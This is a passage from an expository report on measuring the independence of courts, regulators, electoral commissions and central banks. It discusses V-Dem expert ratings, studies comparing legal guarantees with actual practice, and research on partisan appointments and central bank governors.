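The result is a best estimate with a margin of uncertainty, which widens when experts disagree or few rated the case. If the estimated probability is 90% that a commission belongs in category 4 and 10% that it belongs in category 3, its score on the original scale is 3.9. The margins can be wide even for much-studied countries. V-Dem puts the United States at 0.57 on its liberal democracy index for 2025, with a 68% probability that the true value lies between 0.51 and 0.62. Small differences between countries or years may therefore not be real.

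V-Dem keeps its experts' names secret, partly because some live under repressive governments and because countries have an interest in swaying the ratings. Outsiders can see each anonymous expert's ratings but cannot check that person's credentials or connections. V-Dem itself looks for suspicious patterns, such as identical answers year after year when other experts report changes. Coppedge and colleagues say V-Dem has discarded the ratings of fewer than a dozen of its more than 5,000 experts. They also tested whether traits such as age, sex and education predicted the ratings. Only country of origin consistently did; experts rated their own country more harshly than experts from elsewhere did.

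### Whether experts have become too pessimistic

V-Dem's model can correct for one strict expert but not for a change of mood that affects all the experts. In 2024, Little and Meng argued in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* that such a change might be happening. Expert ratings showed democracy declining around the world, but more objective indicators, such as how well governing parties do in elections, showed little decline over the previous decade. Little and Meng suggested that experts might have become more pessimistic, or that leaders might have switched to subtler methods that the objective indicators miss. If experts did become more pessimistic, V-Dem's scores for courts and electoral commissions could fall even where governments interfere no more than before.

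The main reply came from researchers who mostly work on V-Dem. In *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*, Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues admit that the model probably could not adjust if all of a country's experts became stricter together. But they argue that if experts in general had become more pessimistic, scores should have fallen nearly everywhere, and they haven't. Between 2012 and 2022, electoral democracy clearly declined in 32 countries, improved in 11 and showed no significant change in more than 100. Scores for freedom of expression often fell, while scores on election questions, including the capacity of electoral commissions, were among the least likely to fall.

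Knutsen and colleagues also checked whether experts had lowered their earlier ratings, as they might if their standards had risen. Fewer than 1.4% had changed any score since 2019, and those who did were not consistently more negative. This is weaker evidence, since experts whose standards have changed may be too busy to revise old answers. Since 2020, V-Dem has asked new experts to rate selected years back to 1900 so that they judge recent events against a longer history.

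Objective indicators have problems too. Knutsen and colleagues cite a dataset on elections in which pairs of coders recording supposedly factual information agreed between 58% and 98% of the time, depending on the question. Facts that everyone can agree on may also be poor evidence. For example, anyone can check whether a country has "democratic" in its official name, but North Korea does and is not a democracy.

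A later experiment tested the pessimism theory more directly. *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions* (Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 334 V-Dem experts, 88% of whom thought that democracy had declined worldwide. About half of them, chosen at random, answered a question about world trends before one about their own country, so that any gloom about the world would be fresh in their minds. On a scale from 0 (substantial decline) to 1 (substantial improvement), they rated their own country's democratic trend at 0.31 on average. Experts who answered in the opposite order gave an average of 0.35, a difference that was not statistically significant. For comparison, the survey also asked about trends in the quality of local restaurants. Experts who had thought about world democracy first rated these significantly lower, at 0.63 rather than 0.71.

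Marquardt and colleagues conclude that experts can judge the subject they know best separately from world trends. The result is reassuring but not decisive, because only about a fifth of V-Dem's experts took part and the margin of error allows for a drop of up to 0.11 in their view of their own country. Most were also already pessimistic, so a reminder may not have made them much more so. In a comparison of the survey answers with actual V-Dem ratings, experts who were gloomier about the world reported somewhat more decline in their own country, but the relationship was small, and their view of local trends mattered more.

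Evidence from outside V-Dem suggests the same thing. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists founded in 2017 to monitor threats to American democracy, has repeatedly surveyed experts and the public. *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion*, written mostly by members of the group, found that experts who had also coded for V-Dem were no more pessimistic than other experts. It could not test the theory directly, and it acknowledges that its own authors are exactly the kind of attentive observers Little and Meng had in mind.

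If experts everywhere became stricter at the same rate, independence scores would fall over time even where independence had not changed, but comparisons between countries in the same year would change little. A modest fall in one country's score therefore deserves more caution than a large gap between two countries.

### Counting reports of pressure

Researchers can also count attempts to interfere, whether or not the head of the body gives in or leaves. They search news and country reports for cases in which politicians threaten a body, demand a decision or attack its leaders. Carola Binder's data on pressure on central banks are an example (see "Pressure on office-holders and their removal"). V-Dem similarly asks its experts how often the government publicly attacked the judiciary's integrity, on a scale from 0 (daily or weekly) to 4 (never). It also asks whether the government removed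 judges arbitrarily, with answers ranging from a massive purge to no removals.

Such counts are likely to miss much of the pressure that matters. If a minister makes a threat over lunch, journalists have nothing to report, and under censorship they may not report even a public threat. Knutsen and colleagues similarly argue that the leaders who most successfully undermine democracy avoid blatant acts that are easy to document. A government that has already filled a body with allies may not need to apply pressure. A count of zero can therefore mean either complete independence or complete control, which is again the problem of observational equivalence.

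Counts can also make interference look worse than it is. A president may attack a central bank in public because it has just refused to cut interest rates, so the attack is partly evidence that the bank is independent. A careless researcher could count the same remark several times if several newspapers report it. Coders also have to decide when criticism becomes pressure, since ministers in a democracy are entitled to say they disagree with a court or a regulator. Countries with a lively press tend to have higher counts even if their governments interfere less.

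It therefore makes sense to measure attacks on courts separately from their independence. V-Dem's index of judicial constraints on the executive combines the two questions on court independence, the two on compliance with rulings, and one on whether the executive respects the constitution. It leaves out public attacks, so a court that keeps ruling against the government doesn't score lower because the government attacks it.

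### Asking the bodies themselves

The people who run a public body know things that no outsider can observe, such as whether the minister called before a decision or whether the board dropped a proposal because it expected trouble. The board's own account may be the only direct evidence of why it dropped a proposal.

Officials have reasons to deny taking orders from the government. A central bank governor who admits to it could unsettle investors, and an electoral commissioner who admits to it casts doubt on the last election. Either might also fear losing their job. Some officials will deny it sincerely, because a loyal appointee who wants the same things as the government may never feel any pressure.

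Other incentives encourage exaggeration. A regulator asking parliament for a bigger budget or a stronger statute has a reason to present itself as under threat, and a head who left after a quarrel may blame politics for their own failure. People also understand the question differently. One regulator may regard a minister's letter as interference, while another sees it as normal consultation.

Former officials can speak more freely than serving ones, but their accounts can conflict, as Macfarlane's and Costello's did over the Australian government's power to overrule its central bank. Both men had reputations to protect, and neither account shows whether the power changed a particular interest rate. Promising anonymity helps less than in an ordinary survey, because a country has only one central bank governor or auditor-general and readers can often guess who answered.

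Hanretty and Koop could check regulators' answers about their statutes against the law, but there is no equivalent source for checking answers about informal pressure. Answers about specific events are easier to verify than answers about independence in general. If an audit office says the finance ministry cut its budget request last year, for example, a researcher can compare the request with the budget parliament passed. This matters for the surveys discussed under "National audit offices: budgets, staff and access to records", which rely heavily on the offices' own answers.

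## Courts: how far constitutional guarantees match practice

Researchers have compared law with practice in courts for longer than in most other public bodies, and their results conflict. Some find that courts with stronger legal guarantees are more independent, some find no relationship, and a few find that the best-protected courts are less independent. Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure formal and actual independence and which countries they include.

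### Comparing the highest courts

In 2003, Lars Feld and Stefan Voigt published separate scores, each from 0 to 1, for the legal and actual independence of countries' highest courts. The legal score averages twelve items, including how judges are appointed and removed, how long their terms are, and how hard the constitution is to amend. The actual score averages eight, including how long judges actually serve, how many have lost their posts since 1960, whether their pay has kept up with inflation, and whether the government carries out the court's rulings.

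*Explaining de facto judicial independence* (Hayo and Voigt, 2003) reports a correlation of only 0.22 between the legal and actual independence of courts across 80 countries. Legal independence therefore accounts for about 5% of the variation in actual independence, similar to the share for Gilardi and Maggetti's 16 regulators.

Hayo and Voigt then tested a long list of other possible influences on actual independence, including press freedom, religion, ethnic divisions and the number of veto players, and dropped those that added nothing to the explanation. For 46 countries, three influences remained: legal independence, national income per head, and public confidence in the legal system. With the other two held constant, a rise of 0.2 in the legal score went with a rise of about 0.11 in the actual score (a coefficient of 0.55). This is less than the 0.2 expected if practice followed the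 law, and the difference is statistically significant.

After adjusting for how much each influence varies between countries, income mattered most and legal independence least. The ranking apparently differed in the 2007 journal version. In a later summary of that version, *The Long-Term Relationship Between De Jure and De Facto Judicial Independence*, Hayo and Voigt (2018) call legal independence the most important single predictor, though they describe its effect as small.

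Hayo and Voigt could include only countries with survey data on public confidence, so their 46 countries were not typical. Fourteen were in western Europe and only three were in Africa. The Czech Republic and Russia had far less independent courts than the model predicted, so Hayo and Voigt gave each its own adjustment, which in effect removes them from the comparison. There are statistical reasons for doing this, but setting aside two of the widest gaps makes the law look like a better guide to practice.

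### Thirteen measures compared

Ríos-Figueroa and Staton (2012), in *An Evaluation of Cross-National Measures of Judicial Independence*, compared thirteen widely used measures, three of legal independence and ten of actual independence. The legal measures were Feld and Voigt's, Linda Camp Keith's, and one by Rafael La Porta and colleagues. The table shows how each legal measure correlates with the ten measures of actual independence.

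| Legal index | What it covers | Range of correlations | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feld and Voigt | Twelve rules on the highest court | −0.03 to 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Keith | Seven guarantees, including secure tenure, final decisions and no military trials of civilians | −0.13 to 0.49 | 0.19 |
| La Porta and colleagues | Judges' length of tenure, and whether their decisions are a source of law | −0.04 to 0.44 | 0.25 |

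Most of the 30 correlations are weak and positive. Only four are negative, and three of those are close to zero. Even the highest, 0.49, is limited evidence about courts in particular, because it comes from a measure of all the constraints on a country's chief executive, including those imposed by the legislature.

The three legal indices also correlate only weakly with one another, at 0.21 to 0.29. They are based on different rules, and the theory behind those choices is unsettled. Researchers disagree, for instance, about whether the safest term for judges is life, a single term without reappointment, or any term that outlasts the politicians who appointed them. Ríos-Figueroa and Staton also question some of the items, such as whether judicial decisions are a source of law, which has more to do with a court's power than with its independence.

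Measures of actual independence correlate better with one another, at 0.21 to 0.75, but they don't all measure the same thing. Ríos-Figueroa and Staton distinguish autonomy, which means that judges decide cases according to their own view of the law, from influence, which means that the government obeys the rulings. Some measures cover only autonomy, while others cover both. A court that rules as it thinks right but is ignored by the government has autonomy without influence. V-Dem's questions, described earlier, cover the two separately.

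Several measures used to gauge judicial independence in practice were designed for another purpose. One is the share of a country's money held in forms other than cash, on the theory that people keep money in banks when they trust the law to protect it. Another combines the strength of the legal system with public order, and gives Cuba a fairly high score. A third is meant to capture practice, but countries can reach its top category only if they have certain legal rules, such as terms of at least seven years for senior judges. Including such rules can produce a correlation between law and practice even if the rules have no effect on how courts work.

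Random measurement errors make a relationship look weaker than it is. If the three legal indices were noisy measures of one underlying quantity, and the ten measures of actual independence were noisy measures of another, a standard statistical correction would raise the average correlation from 0.21 to about 0.6. That figure is probably too high, because the legal indices seem to capture different sets of rules. Still, the weak correlation is not good evidence that the law is irrelevant, because both sets of measures are poor.

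Ríos-Figueroa and Staton also checked whether the measures predict outcomes that independent courts should help produce. They repeated one well-known study of economic development and another of political rights, using each measure in turn. In both, seven of the nine measures of actual independence they could test had a statistically significant relationship with the outcome in the expected direction. This is some evidence that the measures are valid, although a rater who knows a country is rich and free may assume that its courts are independent.

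### How missing countries change the results

Many of the datasets leave out poor countries, and the measures agree less well in the poor countries they do cover. Among countries below the median income, Feld and Voigt's score for actual independence correlates negatively with another measure of actual independence, based on the US State Department's human rights reports. A researcher who gets the same answer from several measures may therefore have shown only that the measures agree about rich countries.

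La Porta and colleagues found that, across 68 countries, moving from the bottom to the top of their legal index was associated with a gain of 1.64 points on a seven-point scale of political rights. When Ríos-Figueroa and Staton estimated the missing data statistically and covered 207 countries, the gain fell to 0.73 and was no longer statistically significant. The estimates for the missing countries are uncertain, but the original result depended on which countries had data.

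### Following the same countries over time

All these comparisons either look at many countries at one point in time or average each country over decades. Hayo and Voigt's 2018 study instead follows 49 countries from 1955 to 2015 and 87 countries from 1975 to 2015. Its legal index combines 25 yes-or-no items from constitutions, such as whether judges' pay is protected and whether the chief justice may serve only one term. Its score for actual independence comes from Drew Linzer and Jeffrey Staton, who used a statistical model to combine eight existing measures.

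The coefficients below show how much higher the actual score is when the legal score is one full point higher.

| Countries | 1955–2015 | 1975–2015 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| All, allowing for persistence from year to year | 0.007 | 0.02 |
| OECD members in the early 1970s | 0.16 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| All others | 0.27 | 0.26 |

The OECD is a group of mostly rich democracies. (For its members in the longer period, the study's text describes the coefficient as negative and insignificant, while its table gives the positive figure shown here.)

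If the coefficient of 0.27 is accurate, a typical difference in legal independence (one standard deviation) is associated with a difference of 0.06 in the score for actual independence. Hayo and Voigt describe this as 0.06 of a standard deviation, but by their own figures it is nearly 0.2 of one, which is still small.

The second row of the table shows an even weaker relationship. A court that was independent last year is nearly always independent this year, so 61 years of data on one country contain far less information than 61 separate cases. When Hayo and Voigt adjust for this, the relationship remains positive and statistically significant but is close to zero. The adjustment gives more weight to short-term changes, so it may miss benefits that take decades to appear. Their tests suggest that formal and actual independence move together in the long run. But when actual independence is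 out of line with the law, only 0.1% to 5% of the gap closes each year, depending on the model, apart from any change already under way. In the short run, stronger guarantees tend to be followed by a slight fall in actual independence.

The first version of Hayo and Voigt's paper, *The Puzzling Long-Term Relationship Between De Jure and De Facto Judicial Independence*, covered 50 countries over 50 years and found a negative relationship overall between legal and actual independence. A later version, with more countries and years, found a positive one. Both versions found a positive relationship outside the OECD, so that result is more dependable. OECD countries had little room to improve, since in the 1975–2015 model, one with a legal score of zero would still have an actual score of 0.92 out of 1.

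### Which comes first

Even a stable correlation would not show that guarantees make courts independent, because the state of the courts may affect what a country writes into its constitution. This reverse causation can bias the results in either direction.

A country with weak courts has more reason to write strong guarantees. Its reformers may want to repair the courts, or its government may want to impress foreign investors and aid agencies. Hayo and Voigt (2003) add that Western consultants often recommend an independent judiciary to poorer countries. This pattern can make guarantees look harmful even when they help. Suppose, hypothetically, that strong guarantees raise a country's score for actual independence by 0.1. If only countries scoring 0.3 adopt them, while countries scoring 0.8 see no need, a researcher will later find scores of 0.4 with guarantees and 0.8 without.

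Other countries adopt constitutional guarantees of independence when their courts are already independent. The guarantees then correlate with independence in practice, and so look effective, even if they changed nothing. They might still help if a later government turns hostile, but a comparison made before that happens can't show it.

Within the European Union, countries with more of the usual legal protections of judicial independence tend to have courts that their own citizens consider less independent. Trust between strangers may explain part of this, since it can influence both law and practice. In countries where people generally trust one another, courts are more independent in practice and the law contains fewer protections, perhaps because people did not feel they needed to write them down.

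Data over time can help show whether the law affects practice or practice affects the law, because a cause should come before its effect. Hayo and Voigt found little sign that changes in actual independence helped to predict later changes in the law. In three of four further tests, actual independence seemed to adjust to the law and not the other way round. However, a figure in Melton and Ginsburg's 2014 study, described below, suggests that practice might sometimes lead to changes in the law.

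Tests of timing can't settle whether constitutional guarantees make courts more independent in practice. If a dictator falls, the new government may write a democratic constitution in the first year and gradually stop pressuring judges over the next five. The legal change would come first and predict the improvement, even though the change of regime caused both. Hayo and Voigt (2016), in *Explaining constitutional change*, found that political changes played a part in changing constitutional protection for courts in up to 100 countries between 1950 and 2005. The same political changes could easily affect how governments treat judges.

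### Why protections may work only together

Melton and Ginsburg (2014), in *Does De Jure Judicial Independence Really Matter?*, argue that protections depend on one another, whereas adding them up assumes that each contributes something on its own. If a president can choose every judge alone, a strict rule on dismissal mainly protects the president's allies. If a neutral council chooses the judges but the president can dismiss them, they start out independent but soon become careful not to anger the president.

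They examined six constitutional protections:

- a statement that the courts are independent
- appointment for life
- a selection procedure that involves a judicial council or at least two separate actors
- a removal procedure that the government can't complete alone
- a short list of permitted grounds for removal, such as crime or misconduct
- protection of judges' salaries

Most of these had no detectable effect on actual independence. Only the rules on selecting and removing judges did, and they worked in combination.

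A likely reason is that these rules give somebody else a say when a government wants to interfere. A president who needs a judicial council to propose a dismissal has to persuade or replace its members, and they may refuse or make the dispute public. A declaration that the courts are independent gives nobody a veto. Life tenure and a guaranteed salary protect judges little if they are easy to remove.

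The effect was strongest in authoritarian regimes and where other institutions check the executive. The first condition is surprising, since authoritarian rulers have the least reason to respect a constitution. One explanation is that courts in established democracies often have other protection, such as a critical press and opposition parties that expect to govern one day, so a better rule adds less. Hayo and Voigt's results for countries outside the OECD fit this explanation. The second condition limits the first, because a ruler who controls the legislature, the council and the police can ignore a removal procedure, while one who shares power with a strong legislature or rival factions may have to follow it.

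The measure of actual independence is a weakness of this study. Melton and Ginsburg used Linzer and Staton's score, as Hayo and Voigt later did. One of its eight components gives full marks only if the president or justice minister cannot directly appoint or remove judges. Countries with good rules on selection and removal therefore gain a small advantage in the score for actual independence, regardless of how their courts behave. One component probably doesn't produce the whole result, but it covers the same rules that Melton and Ginsburg found to matter.

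If this finding is right, indices that add up protections will predict practice poorly, which could explain some of the weak correlations above. It is also a reason to test particular rules against particular behaviour, as in the research on constitutional amendment.

### Whether hard-to-amend constitutions protect courts

Entrenchment protects a rule from being changed by an ordinary majority. Its effect on courts should depend on constitutional rigidity, or how hard the constitution is to amend. A government that dislikes a court's reading of a statute can pass a new statute, but it needs an amendment to override a ruling based on the constitution. The harder amendments are to pass, the less the court has to fear being overruled.

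Suppose that three governing parties are veto players, meaning that each must agree before a law can pass, and that their preferred policies are at 2, 5 and 8 on a scale from 0 to 10. They can't agree to change a policy between 2 and 8, because any move would make at least one of them worse off. If the court prefers 9 and interprets a statute to set the policy there, all three parties prefer 8 and will pass a new law to overrule it. But if a constitutional amendment also needs the consent of regional assemblies that prefer 10, the court can base its ruling on the constitution, and the ruling will stand because the assemblies won't agree to move from 9 to 8. The extra veto player widens the range of rulings that the court can make without being overruled.

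The court might not use this freedom, because judges who want the same policy as the government will uphold its laws however hard the constitution is to amend. The theory predicts that courts will rarely rule against the government where amendment is easy, and that both the average rate of adverse rulings and the variation between countries will rise as amendment gets harder.

The most direct test of this uses the Comparative Law Project, a database of constitutional cases in the highest courts of 45 countries in 2003. The database includes all of a country's cases or, where there were more than 200, a random sample of at least 200. The test counts a case only if the government that adopted the policy was still in office when the court ruled. Overturning Barack Obama's health-care law while he was president would count as a sign of independence, while overturning it under Donald Trump would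 not, since Trump opposed the law too. For each country, the strike rate is then:

strike rate = policies ruled unconstitutional ÷ all policies ruled constitutional or unconstitutional

Among the thirty democracies with enough data, strike rates were higher in countries with more rigid constitutions, a relationship that was statistically significant after allowing for whether the country had a separate constitutional court. Strike rates also varied more among countries with more rigid constitutions, but the difference was too small to be statistically significant in such a small sample. A further test supported the idea that rigidity is a necessary condition for high strike rates.

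The strike rates are hard to believe as measures of independence. Italy, Canada and Romania score 100%, while India and Israel score zero, even though India's Supreme Court has claimed the power to strike down even constitutional amendments since 1973. The rule that the same government must still be in office probably leaves very few cases in some countries. Any election in a parliamentary system counts as a change of government, even if the same parties return to power, so a law has to be passed, challenged and decided within one term. The database also covers only decisions published online.

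Even with plenty of cases, a low rate of striking down laws doesn't show whether judges are obedient or independent. Tenure data have the same problem. The government may have drafted its laws carefully because it knew the court would reject anything else, so even the most powerful court would have nothing to strike down. Ríos-Figueroa and Staton point out that a court can also strategically avoid controversial cases and so appear both independent and well obeyed.

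The comparison can't show causation either. It covers one year, so it doesn't follow any country before and after a change in its amendment rules. Countries with rigid constitutions may differ in other ways, such as having more parties or a longer tradition of judicial review.

Comparisons over time within a single country partly answer this objection because they hold its history and legal tradition roughly constant. In Italy between 1956 and 1992, disputes over the constitutionality of laws became more frequent as the number of parties needed to revise the constitution grew. Mexico's Supreme Court became more willing to strike down the sitting government's laws after the long-ruling PRI lost the presidency in 2000 and power was divided among more parties. But the variation in both cases was in how widely the parties divided power. The same written amendment rule can be a much smaller obstacle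 when a single party has the votes to meet it than when several parties share power.

The test measures whether courts in rigid systems overrule governments more often. Its most important limit for entrenching a new body's independence is that it does not measure whether governments break a guarantee of tenure or funding less often when the guarantee is harder to repeal. Measuring that would require comparing how often governments broke similar guarantees in statutes and in constitutions. Hayo and Voigt's *Judicial Independence* studies the size of the gap directly, and the section "What makes legal guarantees hold" discusses its results.

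The test also includes only democracies, on the assumption that their governments generally obey court rulings, so it can't show what entrenchment achieves under a government willing to ignore the constitution. Even among governments that obey every ruling, a rigid constitution only stops them from reversing a court's decisions. It offers less protection against a government that chooses judges who will decide in its favour.

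## Appointing allies to legally independent bodies

In December 2006, Portugal's Socialist government overruled a proposal by the country's independent energy regulator to let electricity network tariffs rise by up to 16%. It capped the increase at 6% by a decree that many people thought broke European law, according to Ennser-Jedenastik in *Credibility vs. Control*. The regulator's head, Jorge Vasconcelos, resigned in protest, and two weeks later the government replaced him with Vítor Santos, an economics professor who had served as a state secretary in earlier Socialist cabinets. Appointing a regulator who shares the government's views is usually lawful, and it makes the government less likely to need to overrule the regulator in public, which is awkward.

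### Why independence makes the post more valuable

A reform that removes a minister's power to overrule an agency can make the choice of its head matter more. In a hypothetical case, a minister wants tariffs to rise by 4% a year. A neutral specialist would allow 8%, and a party colleague who knows the industry would allow 5%. While the minister can overrule the agency, tariffs rise by 4% whoever runs it, so the minister can appoint the specialist and take credit for a sound choice. After the reform, tariffs will rise by 8% under the specialist or 5% under the colleague. If the reform also gives the head a secure six-year term, the choice will affect bills for six years. Voters may still blame the minister for those bills.

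Legal independence takes away the minister's power over decisions, but politicians usually keep some power over appointments. A head whom the minister can neither instruct nor dismiss has little reason to obey, so the minister does better to pick someone who already shares their aims, such as low tariffs. Even then, the appointee may make decisions the politician dislikes. Donald Trump chose Jerome Powell to chair the US Federal Reserve but, as Ioannidou and colleagues recount, repeatedly threatened to fire him when the Fed raised interest rates in 2018.

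Political scientists have long argued that politicians give more freedom to officials who share their aims, an idea known as the ally principle. In *The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies*, Ennser-Jedenastik (2016) reverses this reasoning, arguing that politicians have a stronger reason to appoint a head who shares their aims when the law has already given an agency its freedom. He cites a study of 15 European democracies by Petr Kopecký, Peter Mair and Maria Spirova, which found that parties now use public appointments mainly to control a scattered public sector, and less to reward supporters.

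Parties' desire to reward supporters could also explain why partisan appointments are more common in more independent agencies. If the ordinary civil service is closed to party appointees, or the public pays less attention to agencies, jobs in independent agencies may be easier to hand out. Parties might then appoint supporters there even if no minister cared about tariffs.

### Why the law might deter governments instead

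Legal independence could also make partisan appointments rarer. Many statutes let several people, parliament or the agency itself choose the head, rather than a single minister, which makes it harder to install an ally. The law may also signal that interference is improper. A government that wants the benefits of a credible regulator may then decide that appointing an ally isn't worth the loss of credibility. A government selling a state telephone company, for instance, can expect a better price if buyers trust the regulator.

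In 2005 Mark Thatcher found little large-scale politicisation at about two dozen regulators in four large European economies, and suggested this kind of calculation as a possible reason. He did not test whether agencies with stronger statutes had fewer partisan appointees. They should have fewer if the law deters governments, but more if governments use appointments to make up for lost powers.

### Party ties at European regulators

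Ennser-Jedenastik compared these predictions using about 700 appointments of chief executives, deputies and board members to more than 100 regulators in 16 western European countries between 1996 and 2013. He counted appointees as government allies if they had joined a governing party, held office or stood for election for it, or worked as an aide to its politicians, or if journalists described them as close to it. He measured legal independence by averaging the two parts of Gilardi's index that cover an agency's head and its board, on a scale from 0 to 100.

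Government allies made up 14% of appointees in the fifth of the sample with the least legal independence and 35% in the fifth with the most. In the three middle fifths, the share was between 20% and 22%.

National habits could explain some of this. Half of Austrian appointees and 41% of French appointees were government allies, while Denmark and Finland had none. Ennser-Jedenastik therefore built a statistical model that controls for the agency's age and number of staff, whether the post was the top one, the strength of veto players and the rule of law, and the year of appointment. One version also controls for other differences between countries, and another for differences between sectors.

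In both versions of the model, each extra point of legal independence raises the odds that the appointee is a government ally by about 3%. These increases compound, so going from 0 to 87, the range in the data, multiplies the odds by roughly thirteen. For an otherwise typical appointment, the modelled probability rises from 3% to 26% in the version with countries and to 28% in the version with sectors. These probabilities are lower than the raw shares partly because the typical post in the model is not the agency's top job, where the odds of a partisan choice are nearly three times as high.

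The controls address only some of the other explanations. A country where parties routinely fill public posts may need a stronger statute to reassure investors, so partisanship could lead to legal independence. Controlling for differences between countries reduces this problem, and Ennser-Jedenastik calculates that more than 60% of the variation in party patronage lies between countries. The rest lies within countries. For example, a government that cares more about electricity prices than about food safety may both give the energy regulator a stronger statute and watch its appointments more closely. The main models control for country or sector, but not both at once.

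The index may produce part of the pattern. It ranks appointment by parliament as more independent than appointment by a minister, which Hanretty and Koop doubted. If the parties in parliament share out the seats on a board, an agency can have both a high score for legal independence and many party members, even if no government tried to make up for lost powers.

Party membership also doesn't prove that an appointee obeys the party. Ennser-Jedenastik leaves open whether these appointments change what regulators decide, and warns that data of this kind can rarely establish causation.

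His earlier results are less clear. In a study of how long about 300 agency heads in the same countries kept their jobs, Ennser-Jedenastik found that government allies held 20% of the top jobs at agencies with low legal independence, 29% at those with medium independence and 23% at those with high independence. The differences were not statistically significant, and he concluded that governments were not using appointments on a large scale to make up for lost influence. This simple comparison covered fewer people and did not adjust for other factors, so it could have missed a real pattern. But if governments appoint allies to gain control, the pattern should be easiest to see among heads, who have the most control. A large survey of senior officials in ministries and agencies in 18 European countries likewise found no evidence that politicians compensate for agencies' autonomy by appointing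 allies.

The evidence that governments compensate for regulators' legal independence by appointing allies is therefore suggestive at best. The evidence that legal independence keeps allies out is weaker still, since neither of Ennser-Jedenastik's datasets shows fewer of them at the most legally independent agencies.

### Scoring the independence of a central bank governor

Central banks allow a different test, because many countries strengthened their laws during the period that researchers can study. Ioannidou and colleagues collected 317 appointments of governors in 57 countries between January 1985 and January 2020. They call an appointment politically motivated if the government chose someone likely to be more loyal to it than to the central bank's mandate. For each appointment they calculate a governor independence index:

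governor independence = (C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₙ) ÷ n

Each C is one criterion, which equals 1 if the appointment looks independent by that criterion and 0 if it does not. The index therefore runs from 0 to 1. In a July 2024 version of the work, Ioannidou and colleagues used six criteria. Ioannidou and colleagues illustrated them with Miguel Ángel Fernández Ordóñez, who became governor of the Bank of Spain in 2006:

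| Criterion | When the appointment counts as independent | Share that qualify | Fernández Ordóñez |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties to the executive | The governor did not come straight from a government job and has no party or family links to those in power | 44% | 0 |
| Succession | The governor was the natural successor, and the predecessor was neither forced out nor refused another term | 13% | 0 |
| Education | The governor has a doctorate in economics or finance | 45% | 0 |
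| Experience | The governor has held at least two kinds of senior post | 78% | 1 |
| Press | English-language newspapers did not portray the choice as political | 63% | 0 |
| Experts | More of the country's economists judged the governor independent than not | 61% | 0 |

Fernández Ordóñez met one of the six criteria, for a score of 0.17. His wife was then a Socialist member of Madrid's regional assembly, and the Socialists governed Spain.

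The 2025 version keeps the formula but only three criteria: ties to the executive, press and experts. Fernández Ordóñez scores 0 on this version. The change makes the index a better measure of loyalty, because a doctorate is weak evidence of whether a governor will resist the finance minister. The results below use the three-criterion index unless otherwise stated.

For the experts' criterion, Ioannidou and colleagues wrote to 587 academic economists in February 2020 and received 262 replies, between three and eight per country. They subtracted the "no" answers from the "yes" answers and divided by all the replies, including "I do not know". If one economist said yes and four said no, the result would be −0.6, and the appointment would count as political.

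The survey asked about each governor's independence at the time of appointment, but an economist answering in 2020 about a governor chosen in 1990 also knew how that governor's term had turned out. The press reports were published within three months of the appointment, so they are less prone to hindsight bias, though they may overlook small countries.

The average score is 0.55, with 0.60 in developed countries and 0.48 in developing ones. Ioannidou and colleagues also compare each country's average with its legal score. Legal scores are highest relative to these appointment-based averages in Bolivia and Venezuela, and lowest in Britain and Australia. Australia's result is consistent with its central bank having been freer than its statute implied.

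### Did stronger laws bring more independent governors?

Average legal independence rose sharply after 1997, while the governors' scores stayed roughly flat. Ioannidou and colleagues compared appointments within the same country over time, controlling for government stability, IMF programmes, whether the previous governor left early, and the new governor's qualifications. A legal score one point higher was associated with a governor score 0.06 higher, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. They repeated the test using only the rules on appointing, protecting and dismissing the bank's leaders, which should matter most here, and the association was again close to zero (0.05).

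The margin of error is fairly wide. On these figures, a reform that raised a bank's legal score by 0.3 could accompany anything from a fall of about 0.10 in the governor's score to a rise of about 0.14. Meeting one more of the three criteria would raise the governor's score by 0.33, so a large improvement is unlikely but a modest one is possible.

A null result could also hide a real effect if governments reform their central banks at difficult moments. Suppose high inflation leads a government to strengthen the law and put a trusted minister in charge of the bank. The benefit of the law and the effect of the crisis might then cancel out.

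To get round this, Ioannidou and colleagues use an instrumental variable, something that influences the law but should not separately influence the choice of governor. Their instrument is the average legal independence of central banks in the region's other countries that year. Governments often copy their neighbours' reforms, so a country is more likely to strengthen its law if its neighbours have strengthened theirs, whatever its own problems. The researchers use this average to predict each country's legal score, then check whether higher predicted scores go with more independent governors.

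The neighbours' laws predicted the country's own law well, but the predicted score still had no significant relationship with appointments (the coefficient was −0.17, with an even wider margin of error than before). The test also fails if a crisis hits a whole region at once, because the crisis could change both the neighbours' laws and the government's choice of governor. Ioannidou and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the result with caution.

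### After central banks gain control of interest rates

If governments appoint allies to replace lost powers, the effect should appear when a central bank starts setting monetary policy for itself. Ioannidou and colleagues test this with the following equation, in simplified form:

governor independence = β₁ × protection + β₂ × (protection × policy control) + β₃ × policy control + other influences

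"Protection" is the legal score for the rules on appointing, keeping and dismissing the bank's leaders. "Policy control" is 0 until the first major reform that lets the bank set monetary policy, and 1 afterwards. In Britain it becomes 1 in 1998.

With all the controls, β₁ is 0.15, β₂ is −1.58 and β₃ is 0.63. Before the bank gains policy control, stronger protection has no clear relationship with the choice of governor. Afterwards, the coefficient on protection is 0.15 − 1.58 = −1.43. For a bank that already sets interest rates, raising the protection score from 0.5 to 0.7 lowers the next governor's predicted score by about 0.29, nearly the value of one of the three criteria. This fits the compensation argument, since the post is most valuable when the governor controls policy and is hard to remove.

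The equation also implies that, at protection scores below about 0.4, gaining policy control is associated with more independent governors, because the positive β₃ outweighs the negative β₂. Policy control alone does not seem to attract political appointees, but they become more common when it comes with strong personal protection.

This result needs more caution than the null result. Countries often pass several central bank reforms together, and Ioannidou and colleagues get similar results when they use the dates of reforms to central bank finances, transparency or lending to the government. They therefore read "policy control" as a sign of a broader gain in independence. The comparison also depends on countries that had one large reform and appointed governors both before and after it.

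The press criterion is a further reason for doubt. In the 2025 version, it shows the same strong negative pattern as the other two criteria. But in the 2024 results, which also allowed for differences between decades, Ioannidou and colleagues found no such pattern (coefficient −0.06). Newspapers may have become more willing to call an appointment political in the same years that central banks gained power.

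### Pressure from the EU and the IMF

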